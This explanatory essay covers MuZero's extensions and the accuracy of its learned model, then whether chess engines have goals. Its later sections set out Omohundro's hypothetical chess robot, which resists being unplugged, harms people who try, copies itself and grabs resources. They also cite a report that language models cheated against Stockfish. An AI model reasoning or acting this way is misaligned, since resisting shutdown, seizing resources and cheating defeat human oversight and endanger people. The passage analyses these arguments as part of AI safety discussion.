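Gumbel MuZero chooses which actions to try by adding a random number to the logarithm of each action's prior and taking the actions with the highest totals. Because the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this samples different actions according to their priors. A sample of two actions includes C about 49 per cent of the time. After the simulations, the program adds a term to each total that rises with the value the search found, then compares the totals again. If that term is large enough to decide the choice, the program averages about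 0.49 instead of 0.2. Danihelka and colleagues prove that, if the values are correct, this method never does worse on average than the network alone.

With more simulations, the program eliminates actions in rounds. Given 200 simulations and 16 actions, it divides about 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until one action is left.

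In Go on a 9×9 board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero was at least as strong as MuZero. For their chess experiment, Danihelka and colleagues used the rules of chess, as AlphaZero does, instead of a learned model, because AlphaZero learns chess faster than MuZero. They found that MuZero learns Go faster than AlphaZero.

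### Too little data

Even 39 days of practice is far more than a person needs to learn a video game. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave their program, EfficientZero, two hours of practice per game. They found that MuZero does poorly with so little data because rewards, values and policies give the model too little information to learn from, so they made three changes.

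1. EfficientZero compares hidden states directly. After an action, the state that g predicted should resemble the state that h computes from the real next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step instead of a few.
2. It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
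3. When it learns from an old game, it relies less on the old moves, which came from a weaker version of the program, and more on its current estimates.

The first change partly reverses MuZero's principle that the hidden state may contain anything. EfficientZero still doesn't have to reconstruct the screen, but its predicted hidden states have to agree with those that h computes from the real screen.

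On a smaller set of Atari games, EfficientZero reached a median of 109 per cent and a mean of 194 per cent of the human score after two hours of play per game. DQN, an early DeepMind program without a model, had reached a median of 96 per cent and a mean of 220 per cent with 500 times as much data.

### Work since 2023

Later programs mostly combine these improvements or make them faster. *SpeedyZero* spreads EfficientZero's training over many processors and reaches human level in Atari games after 35 minutes of training. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines EfficientZero with a Gumbel search that can handle continuous actions. It outperformed DreamerV3, a leading general method that learns a model but does not search a tree, in 50 of 66 tasks with limited data.

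*OptionZero* (2025) adds learned "options", which are sequences of actions that the search can treat as a single step. This lets the search look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

MuZero has to build its tree one state at a time, because each run of g needs the hidden state before it and each selection depends on the visits so far. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) replaces g with a transformer that computes a whole section of the tree at once, and replaces the visit counts with a measure of how uncertain each value is. It trained 11 times faster than MuZero on a simulated moon landing and 2.5 times faster in a small maze, with about the same final scores. Both tasks are much simpler than chess or most Atari games, so the gain on harder problems is unknown.

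By 2026, MuZero had entered the textbooks, with Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covering it among the standard methods of planning with a model. Researchers also use its extensions as ready-made tools. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), for example, describes a program that combines the Gumbel search with Stochastic MuZero's treatment of chance. The strongest chess engines, however, still have the rules of chess written into the program, because these rules are exact and take very little computation to apply.

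## How accurate MuZero's model is

MuZero's training does not guarantee value equivalence, so researchers have to measure how close the model gets to it. They have done this mostly in small games and simple control tasks, and found that the model is fairly accurate for the actions the program usually takes and much less accurate for others.

### What value equivalence requires

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define value equivalence through a calculation that looks one step ahead. It needs a policy, which is any rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives a number to every state. From a state s, the calculation gives

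the average of r + γ · v(s′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the next state. The average covers the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every state, policy and function.

Suppose a corridor has three squares and a lamp. The program scores 1 point when it reaches the right-hand square, which ends the game, and the discount is 0.9. In one world the lamp switches on or off at every step, and in another it never changes. Always moving right from the left-hand square is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in both worlds. Any other policy that depends only on position also has the same value in both. A model that tracks only position therefore fits both worlds equally well. That model would be useless if the program later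 had to score points by keeping the lamp on.

Whether a model fits depends on which functions the comparison includes. Suppose v is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and the program moves right from the left-hand square with the lamp on. The calculation gives 0 in the first world, where the lamp goes off, and 0.9 in the second, so no single model can fit both. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models fit, until only a perfect model does.

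In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped these arbitrary functions and required only that each policy in the set have the same value in the model as in the real environment. Many models can meet this requirement, even if the set contains every possible policy. In a small maze of four rooms, one such model often predicted diagonal moves, which the real maze does not allow. It still gave every policy its correct value because its errors cancelled out.

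A model of this kind can be enough for perfect planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about the value of even one of these policies, because that policy may be the best one.

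For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, the same paper shows that training limits the error only for the policy MuZero currently plays. When the researchers added a term for policies from earlier in training, the median score on 57 Atari games rose slightly. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss, as normally used, does not always lead to the correct model and values.

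### Errors away from the program's usual play

To measure the errors, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. The versions they used had no randomness. Starting from a real state, they compared the rewards a sequence of actions would actually earn with the rewards the model predicted. In Cart Pole, the program earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. If the pole fell after seven steps and the model predicted it would stay up for ten, the error would be about 3.

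When the actions came from the program's own play, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with their length, becoming much larger over 50 steps. It grew even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) over which training had unrolled the model, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

The model's errors tended to be larger for sequences of actions that the program was less likely to choose. The researchers found this by listing every possible sequence of a fixed length, such as the 256 sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, and ranking them by that likelihood. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the program's play became less varied.

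They also used the model from one stage of training to predict the results of the same copy's play at another stage. Each model was most accurate for play from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later play. This limits how much a search can improve the program at once. If the model undervalues a better way of playing, searching longer won't reveal it. MuZero can still improve gradually, since each small change in its play produces new games for the model to learn from.

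### Why the search needs the policy prior

He et al. next tested the search without the policy prior by giving every action an equal prior. To isolate the model's contribution, they also removed the value network from the search. Each simulation instead continued from its leaf with random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards.

| Task | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
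|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did not beat the prior alone |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the same search improved performance much more when it used the real environment instead of the learned model. When MuZero also used its value network, search substantially improved its performance in all three tasks, including Breakout.

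The prior helps because it appears in the second term of the selection rule. After 50 simulations, with c at 1.25, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 has a second term of only 0.09, so the search may never try it. If four actions had equal priors, the term would be 2.21, and the search would soon try them all. Training makes the prior match the actions the program usually takes, which are also the actions the model has the most data about, so a search that follows the prior stays mostly where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the simulated lines had smaller errors with the prior than without it.

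A longer search can make up for a bad prior when the search uses written rules, because the bad prior mainly wastes time. With a learned model, a longer search without the prior also adds more false predictions. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, extra simulations narrowed the gap between searches with and without the prior much less when the searches used the learned model than when they used written rules.

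The value function has a similar weakness. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. With the real game, the value function was the only learned part the search used, so the researchers concluded that its estimates were probably poor for actions the program rarely takes. A breadth-first search picks the action with the highest value, so one large overestimate is enough to make it choose a bad action.

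### What the hidden states contain

In the task MountainCar, a program has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) plotted the hidden states of a MuZero that described the car with only four numbers. The states that h computed from real observations formed a distorted map of the car's positions and speeds, although no part of the loss required this. But when the researchers started from one real state and applied g repeatedly, the hidden states followed a different path from the one h produced for the same car movements.

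The model could still guide the car. The researchers tested "blindfolded" programs, which received real observations only at intervals and relied on the model in between. All of them solved the task with ten steps between observations, although the model was unrolled over only three steps in training. One version, which had extra training to keep the states from g close to those from h, succeeded with 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an attempt. These results come from a single run of each version, and MountainCar is a very simple world.

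In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. They tested 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where five stones in a row win) and three Atari games. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength, but training with it pushes MuZero to keep visible details in the hidden state that an ordinary MuZero might drop.

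In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were mostly right after a few applications of g and became blurry by the twentieth. In Atari, small moving objects were decoded least accurately. The ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred, even in some pictures decoded straight from h, before g had predicted anything. Over whole games, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones, while the decoded screens diverged from the real ones once the model predicted beyond the five steps used in training.

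The hidden state may contain information about the ball even when the ball is missing from the picture. This program averaged 359 points in Breakout, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball also covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. Accurate pictures, like those for Go, are better evidence of what the model has learned than inaccurate ones.

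The decoder also shows what happens when the search breaks the rules. In one Gomoku tree, a branch placed a stone on an occupied point. Another continued after Black had won, and White completed a row of five. The decoded boards for these positions were blurred, but White's late row did not change the value, which still favoured Black. In 500 games that the researchers continued past the end, the predicted result stayed accurate for about ten further moves. Positions past the end of the game make up a larger share of the tree late in a game and in longer searches, when few legal moves are left to explore.

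### How averaging absorbs errors, and when it fails

As in AlphaZero's search, averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. If four estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, their average is exactly right. But if all four are 0.2 too high, so is their average.

Guei and colleagues found that in Go, single predictions became less accurate the further ahead the model looked from the real position, but an average over 15 or 30 successive predictions had a much smaller error. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference because the predictions were consistently too high or too low, although the error stayed within a narrow range. Such an error does little harm if it is about the same for every action, because the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

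Guei and colleagues also argue theoretically that an action's average in the search equals its true value plus the mean error of the simulations through it. If that mean error shrinks towards zero as simulations accumulate, the search still settles on the best action. They base this condition on their measurements and do not prove that it holds for MuZero in general. The condition fails when many positions in the tree share the same error, as when KataGo misjudges rings.

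Very large search trees can hurt performance because they are also deeper. In Go and Gomoku, searches averaged about 15 steps deep with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000, but training had unrolled the model for only five steps. Extra simulations average out more of the random error, but they also rely on predictions further from the real position and give the search more chances to find an action whose value the model overestimates. This overestimation may matter more than the model's accuracy, as *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in other programs.

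The balance between these effects differs by game. In Guei's tests, MuZero's performance in Go and Gomoku kept improving with more simulations, while in Pong it stayed at its best score throughout. Its performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### How much search adds when MuZero plays

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and Atari when they introduced MuZero. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, even when both had 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches improved play slightly up to about 100 simulations, then made it slightly worse. They suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

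A less accurate model may not be the whole explanation, because some tasks need little search once the network is trained. Hamrick and colleagues studied each use of search separately in eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three tasks of controlling a simulated body. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
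|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute its training targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training, and an experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues supports this. When they trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that uses no search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score than it did with search. Training with search worked even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions.

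In a separate comparison that left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues found that search after training scored 7.4 points higher than the network alone. Of all eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot, in which the program swings up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly. When they raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the standard search.

A more accurate model would have made little difference. When the search used the real game instead of the learned model, 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points over the standard program. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, with a score that more than doubled with 625 simulations. However, the real game also gave the search information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In most of the tasks, the trained network had probably already learned what a search could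 find, or the task needed little looking ahead. Even in Go and Sokoban, programs that trained with search trees only two steps deep learned to play reasonably well.

Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then tested them on new mazes, where search might be expected to help more because the network's first guess is less reliable. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. Searching with the real game instead of the model helped more, but the programs still did much worse than they would have done after training on the new mazes.

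### A planner or a better evaluator

He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's learned model mainly gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and that much of the program's success comes from this rather than from planning. Running g and f several times adds computation, much as extra layers would, and this can improve the program's estimates even if the model predicts the results of unusual actions poorly. This account fits the failure of search without the prior and the small benefit of search after training in most of Hamrick's tasks.

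MuZero may instead really plan, but with a model that is reliable only near its usual play. He's own results partly support this. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search improved on the prior even without the value network, so the improvement had to come from the model's reward predictions for different actions. The blindfolded programs in MountainCar also relied on the model to track the car between observations.

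The strongest evidence of planning comes from Go, where MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero when both had a hundred times as long to search as in training. MuZero probably could not have done this unless g kept track of how each move changes the board. Guei and colleagues decoded accurate boards after several moves, which also suggests that g does this, although the decoder's training encouraged that accuracy.

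The two accounts are compatible, and how much each matters probably varies by game. MuZero plans in Go in much the same sense as AlphaZero, while in most Atari games its trained network accounts for most of its score. It is less clear how accurate the Go model is outside normal play. He et al. did not test a board game, and Guei et al. used a 9×9 board and a much smaller network than DeepMind's. A more direct test would be to remove the prior from a full-strength MuZero in Go or chess and see whether its search still found good moves.

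## Whether a game engine has a goal

Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero all choose moves by looking at where each move leads, although MuZero does this less reliably in Atari than in Go. Whether this gives them the goal of winning depends on the definition of "goal". Writers on AI use several definitions, and the engines fit some much better than others.

### Goals as a way to predict moves

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive definition, with a chess computer as his main example. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent might predict the computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the currents through the circuits. From the design stance, the opponent works through the program. Neither is practical with a good chess computer, so the opponent takes the intentional stance, assuming that the machine has certain goals (such as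 checkmate), constraints (the rules) and information (the position), and then working out the most rational move.

In the chess ending with the undefended pawn on a7, seven of White's 19 legal moves let Black checkmate immediately. Six move the rook off the back row, and the seventh puts it on c1, where Black's rook captures it with mate. Anyone who assumes White is playing to win can rule out all seven without knowing whether White is Stockfish, AlphaZero, MuZero or a person.

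In Dennett's account, a thing has goals only relative to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting it, so he does not claim that the computer really has desires. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a mechanism when redesigning it. He also calls its rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer, unlike any person or animal, is a machine for playing chess.

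The intentional stance is less useful for predicting single moves than it was in 1971, because people can no longer find the best move as well as an engine can. It is still useful for predicting who will win. Dennett warned that such predictions fail where the design has a weakness. For example, someone who assumed KataGo was playing to win would expect it to save a ring of its stones, but it often doesn't. The adversary that beat KataGo predicted its replies by running KataGo's own network, which amounts to taking the design stance. The assumption that MuZero plays for points also fails in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored none.

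### Goals as what a search ranks

Under a stricter definition, based on a program's internal workings, a system has a goal if it compares possible actions by their expected outcomes and takes the one that scores best. The blog Cold Takes uses "aim" similarly, for choices, calculations and plans that lead to a particular type of outcome, as when a chess program aims for checkmate. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature but does not qualify because, as *The Road to Wanting* from If Anyone Builds It notes, it neither predicts consequences nor searches through possible actions.

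Stockfish and AlphaZero both qualify as having a goal, because their searches score each move by where it leads. MuZero ranks actions the same way, but uses only its network's estimates. If its learned model mainly improves its value estimates in Atari games, then MuZero compares outcomes in those games only in a weak sense.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a related definition that equates goal-directed behaviour with planning from a model. The definition allows a learned model, so it would include MuZero.

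Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks search often produces goal-directed behaviour but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. People pursue goals, although nobody has found a scoring formula in the brain. And a program could search for an action whose name begins with the letter A, but that hardly counts as a goal.

### What happens when the rules change

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in a new situation by working out what would best achieve some goal. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by applying minimax to the rules and the other by looking up each move in a table that covers every position. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the program using the table loses to almost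 anyone.

The three engines would respond differently to such a change. Suppose a programmer changes the written rules so that the player who gives checkmate loses, but retrains nothing. In the ending, White can now safely take the pawn on a7, because Black would lose by giving mate on c1.

- Stockfish's search would treat the mate as a loss for Black and stop avoiding the capture for that reason. Its evaluation network would still judge other positions by the standards of ordinary chess, so it would play badly until the end of the game came within reach of its search.
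- AlphaZero would behave similarly, since the written rules also score finished games in its search. Its priors and values would be misleading everywhere else.
- MuZero would probably go on avoiding the capture, because its network would still value the checkmate as a near-certain loss for White.

By this test, Stockfish and AlphaZero have a little of the minimax program's flexibility, while MuZero behaves more like the table until it has trained on games under the new rules. MuZero can still handle new positions in ordinary chess, which a table could do only if someone had filled in every entry. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the rules are new or only the positions are.

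### Why "it maximises something" predicts nothing

Some writers argue that any sufficiently intelligent system must be goal-directed, whatever its design. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. Starting with tea, they pay for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up with the same drink and three pence less. An intelligent system should avoid losses from such incoherent preferences. Theorems show that a system with consistent enough preferences acts as if it maximised its expected utility, which is the average of the numbers it assigns to possible outcomes, weighted by probability. These writers then treat a utility maximiser as having a goal.

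In 2018, Shah argued that the last step fails, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. For any program, one can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the program would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The program then gets the maximum at every step by doing what it does. Consider a chess program that writes each move as a starting square and a target square and always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. In the endgame, it moves White's rook from a1 to a2 and allows mate. It has still maximised its own U, just as Stockfish maximises its own U when it avoids the mate.

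So knowing that a program maximises some utility function does not help an observer predict its next move, because the observer must already know the program's behaviour to write down U. The claim that an engine maximises its expected result does help, because it fixes the utilities in advance at 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. That claim rules out seven of White's moves in the ending, and the alphabetical program's play would immediately disprove it.

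Shah's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for calling engines goal-directed, but it means the case must rest on facts about engines rather than on intelligence alone. A simple utility function predicts most of their moves, and Stockfish and AlphaZero contain readable code that scores finished games.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that despite Shah's objection, coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim is about how advanced AI might develop, so it has little bearing on game engines, which people have already built or trained to favour one outcome.

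Other researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on Dennett's idea. It models how a system would behave if it were optimising a given utility function, then scores how well the model predicts what the system does. In the ending, random guessing gives each of White's moves a probability of about 5 per cent. If assuming that White is playing to win gives the move actually played a probability of 50 per cent, the assumption helps predict White's play. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose testing instead whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. Chess has a sparse reward, since it comes only at the end of the game.

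*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no such measure can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett would probably accept this, because he said much the same about the intentional stance. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to know whether an engine has a goal independently of any observer.

### The case that engines have no goals

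The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction, uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, nothing an opponent does can make Stockfish go easy on them, and if they block its plan, it immediately makes another.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes this. It accepts that an engine optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. But it argues that many different utility functions look like "trying to win" within chess, and only a few of them would still look like that in the wider world. Training does not favour those few, because any part of the network that dealt with the world outside the board would be wasted. The post points to several things that an engine trying to win would do but real engines don't.

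None of the three engines seeks further games. This is evidence only against their having the goal of winning as many games as possible, since a player who wants to win the present game has no reason to look for another.

An engine ignores illegal moves, whereas a person whose opponent cheated would complain or claim the game. Stockfish 19 shuts down if it receives an invalid position, which nobody playing to win would choose to do. This is the poster's best example because it concerns the game in progress.

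Stockfish does not set traps for weaker opponents. Minimax assumes the best reply, so Stockfish may pass over a move that would probably fool a beginner. This is a result of how it models its opponent, and is little evidence of whether it has a goal. The program that beat KataGo did exploit a weakness in its opponent, because its training and search were both directed at KataGo.

The searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained receives only the current position, so it does not treat successive positions as parts of one game. This does not apply to MuZero, which also receives earlier positions.

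**It gets no reward after training.** The poster finds it odd to say that a program is trying to win when it is no longer rewarded for winning. But an engine can rank outcomes without receiving a reward during play. AlphaZero's search still ranks wins above losses after training, and MuZero still chooses actions in Atari games by their predicted rewards, even if nobody records the score. Deep Blue is an even clearer case, since it had hardly any reward-based training.

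One commenter replied that MIRI's point was that a superintelligent system would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish would become dangerous. A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* agreed, and added that the poster had confused having goals with being general. In this view, chess engines do pursue goals, and they are safe because they can produce only a small set of outputs. The staff member described the chess example as an answer to two common objections: that AI will never beat people at intellectual tasks, and that it will never pursue an aim robustly over a long time.

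The poster thought an engine lacks a desire to win because its training is narrow, and doubted that the number of outputs is what matters. A language model can produce almost any text, but the poster expected that training it to play excellent chess would not make it want to win, because nothing in the training would reward that desire.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The poster complains that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it. *The Problem* does define goal-oriented behaviour, which an AI shows when it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome". Stockfish fits this if the board counts as the world. The poster's own definition requires a simple aim that also explains what the system does outside its training, and under that definition Stockfish has no goal of winning. Both sides make the same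 predictions about Stockfish, but they disagree about whether systems with wider training and more options will keep to a goal as strictly as Stockfish does, and studying an engine that can only play chess can't settle that.

### Ngo's six abilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks goal-directed agency into six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Ability | What it requires | Game engines |
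|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None: the model covers the game and leaves out the computer running the program |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | High, but only within the game |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | High in Stockfish and AlphaZero; in MuZero, limited by the accuracy of its model |
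| Scale | Taking account of effects far away and far in the future | Very low: nothing after the end of the game counts |
| Coherence | Being united behind the plan it judges best | Fairly high, although engines search again at every move |
| Flexibility | Changing plans as circumstances change | High for new moves, low for new rules |

MuZero's horizon in Atari is even shorter than it appears in the table, because its discount makes a point scored 1,000 steps later worth only a twentieth of a point. Networks that play without search play less coherently. For example, the network from Ruoss and colleagues sometimes switched between winning plans.

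Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of the six abilities, and that a satnav has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic. An engine is well ahead of both on planning and flexibility. Ngo is concerned about AI systems that would seek power as a means to their ends, but an engine lacks the two abilities that would connect its plans to anything beyond the game.

Ngo also distinguishes the objective for which people design or select a system from any goal of the system's own. Insects help run complex societies without understanding what their behaviour achieves, and Ngo suspects that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, is competent in the same way. A search engine is harder to classify. Like an insect, AlphaZero doesn't understand why anyone would want to win at chess, but winning is more than the reason people built it, because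 the program calculates its chances of winning before every move.

### One position, two tests

Suppose Stockfish is playing Black in the same ending. If White's rook takes the pawn on a7, Stockfish mates by moving its rook to c1. If White instead moves the pawn from h2 to h3, White's rook still guards the back row, so moving to c1 would only lose Black's rook. Stockfish would not play that move. It would probably defend its pawn, for example by moving the rook to a8, which keeps it a pawn ahead with some chance of winning later. AlphaZero and MuZero would adapt in much the same way.

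Now suppose White's player offers to resign if Black prints the word "please". Someone who cared only about the result would print it. Stockfish still moves its rook to a8, because the offer is not part of the position it receives and printing a word is not on its list of moves. An extra hour of thinking would not help, since Stockfish would use it to search more chess positions.

| Sense of "goal" | Stockfish changes its plan when White's move changes | Stockfish does not respond to the offer |
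|---|---|---|
| An assumption that predicts behaviour | Supports it | Narrows the goal to winning by legal moves |
| Outcomes that a search ranks | Supports it | No evidence either way, because the search never considered the offer |
| A simple aim that also holds outside chess | No evidence either way | Counts against it |
| Ngo's abilities | Supports planning, consequentialism and flexibility | Fits the lack of self-awareness |

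The second test can't distinguish the poster's view that the engine has no goal outside chess from the MIRI view that it has a goal but few options, because both predict that nothing will happen. A person who never heard the offer would not accept it either, however much they wanted to win. Telling the two views apart would take a system that could understand the offer, was able to accept it, and still played on. Some language models have been in roughly that position, and *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that several cheated when researchers set them to play against Stockfish.

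## Why game engines stay inside the game

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in 1960, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, both used game-playing machines as the example in well-known warnings about AI. Both men assumed a machine that could affect more than the game.

### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed programs that learned to play draughts. Between games, the programs adjusted the weights in their evaluation to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, who wrote such a program, put the time at eight to ten hours. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations.

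Wiener worried about learning machines used outside games, above all in nuclear war, and did not expect a program to do harm by playing draughts. An army would have to train its machine on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for victory in the war game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. It might also act too fast for anyone to understand the mistake and step in. Wiener therefore wrote that people who use such machines should make sure the purpose they put in is "the purpose which we really desire".

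Samuel replied in *Science* four months later that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1981) later called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He was right about draughts programs, but Wiener's war machine does harm without a will of its own, by following the rules for victory that people gave it. Omohundro's argument is about the subsidiary intentions that Samuel mentioned.

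### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful unless people design it carefully. His example was a robot that plays chess. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the reasoning more fully:

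1. The robot's goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players.
2. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected number of wins.
3. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games.
4. It therefore tries to prevent this, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.
5. Its goal counts only wins, so harming people costs it nothing. If someone keeps trying to unplug it, it tries to stop that person permanently.

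Suppose the robot wins nine games a day, and its owner plans to unplug it tomorrow night. If it cooperates, it wins nine more games. If it resists successfully and runs for another year, it wins 3,285. Even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth about 33 wins, so the robot would resist even if failure meant being unplugged immediately.

Omohundro derives the robot's other behaviour in the same way, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states each case as a single conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess and more resources help, the robot should try to get more resources. Each conditional also depends on what the robot can represent and do. Omohundro includes both abilities in his definition of an intelligent system, which pursues its goal by "taking actions in the world".

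| Behaviour | Omohundro's reason | What the robot must represent | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists being turned off | It plays no chess while it is off | Itself as a machine that people can unplug | Affect those people or its power supply |
| Acquires resources | Computing power, chess books and tutors improve its play | How hardware and money affect its strength | Obtain them outside the game |
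| Protects its goal | If it also had to play draughts, it would play less chess | Its own goal and the effect of changing it | Block changes to its program |
| Copies itself | Copies can play more chess | Its program as something other computers can run | Put the program on those computers |
| Improves its algorithms | Better search wins more games | How its own program works | Rewrite the program |

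Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero meet none of the requirements in the last two columns. Suppose Stockfish is playing White in the ending with the undefended pawn on a7, and its owner plans to unplug the computer after the next move. The position is the same as before, so Stockfish searches the same tree and chooses the same move. Being unplugged would prevent it from winning any more games, but that doesn't affect its choice.

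Omohundro also argued that restrictions would not hold, because an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. His argument again assumes that the machine can represent the barrier. AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, so no branch of its tree contains an attempt to get around the rules.

### The argument as a theorem

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Its choices depend on its resources, such as energy or technology. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state, and it is indifferent to a region whose final state doesn't affect that sum.

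In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it scores one point for each 1 in region A, which contains 0, 0 and 1, and nothing for region B, which contains 1, 0 and 1. Using only A, it can burn one 0 and flip the other, for a score of 2. If it burns two of B's bits instead, it can flip both 0s in A and score 3. The best plan therefore destroys most of B, even though the agent is indifferent to B.

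Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. Let u be the best score the agent can reach without B's resources, and U the score it can reach with them. If it can take those resources without a lasting cost, and if

U > u + Δ,

every best plan takes resources from B. Here Δ is the largest difference that the state of B can make to the agent's utility. It is 0 for an indifferent agent, but in the example the result holds for any Δ below 1, so caring slightly about B does not protect it.

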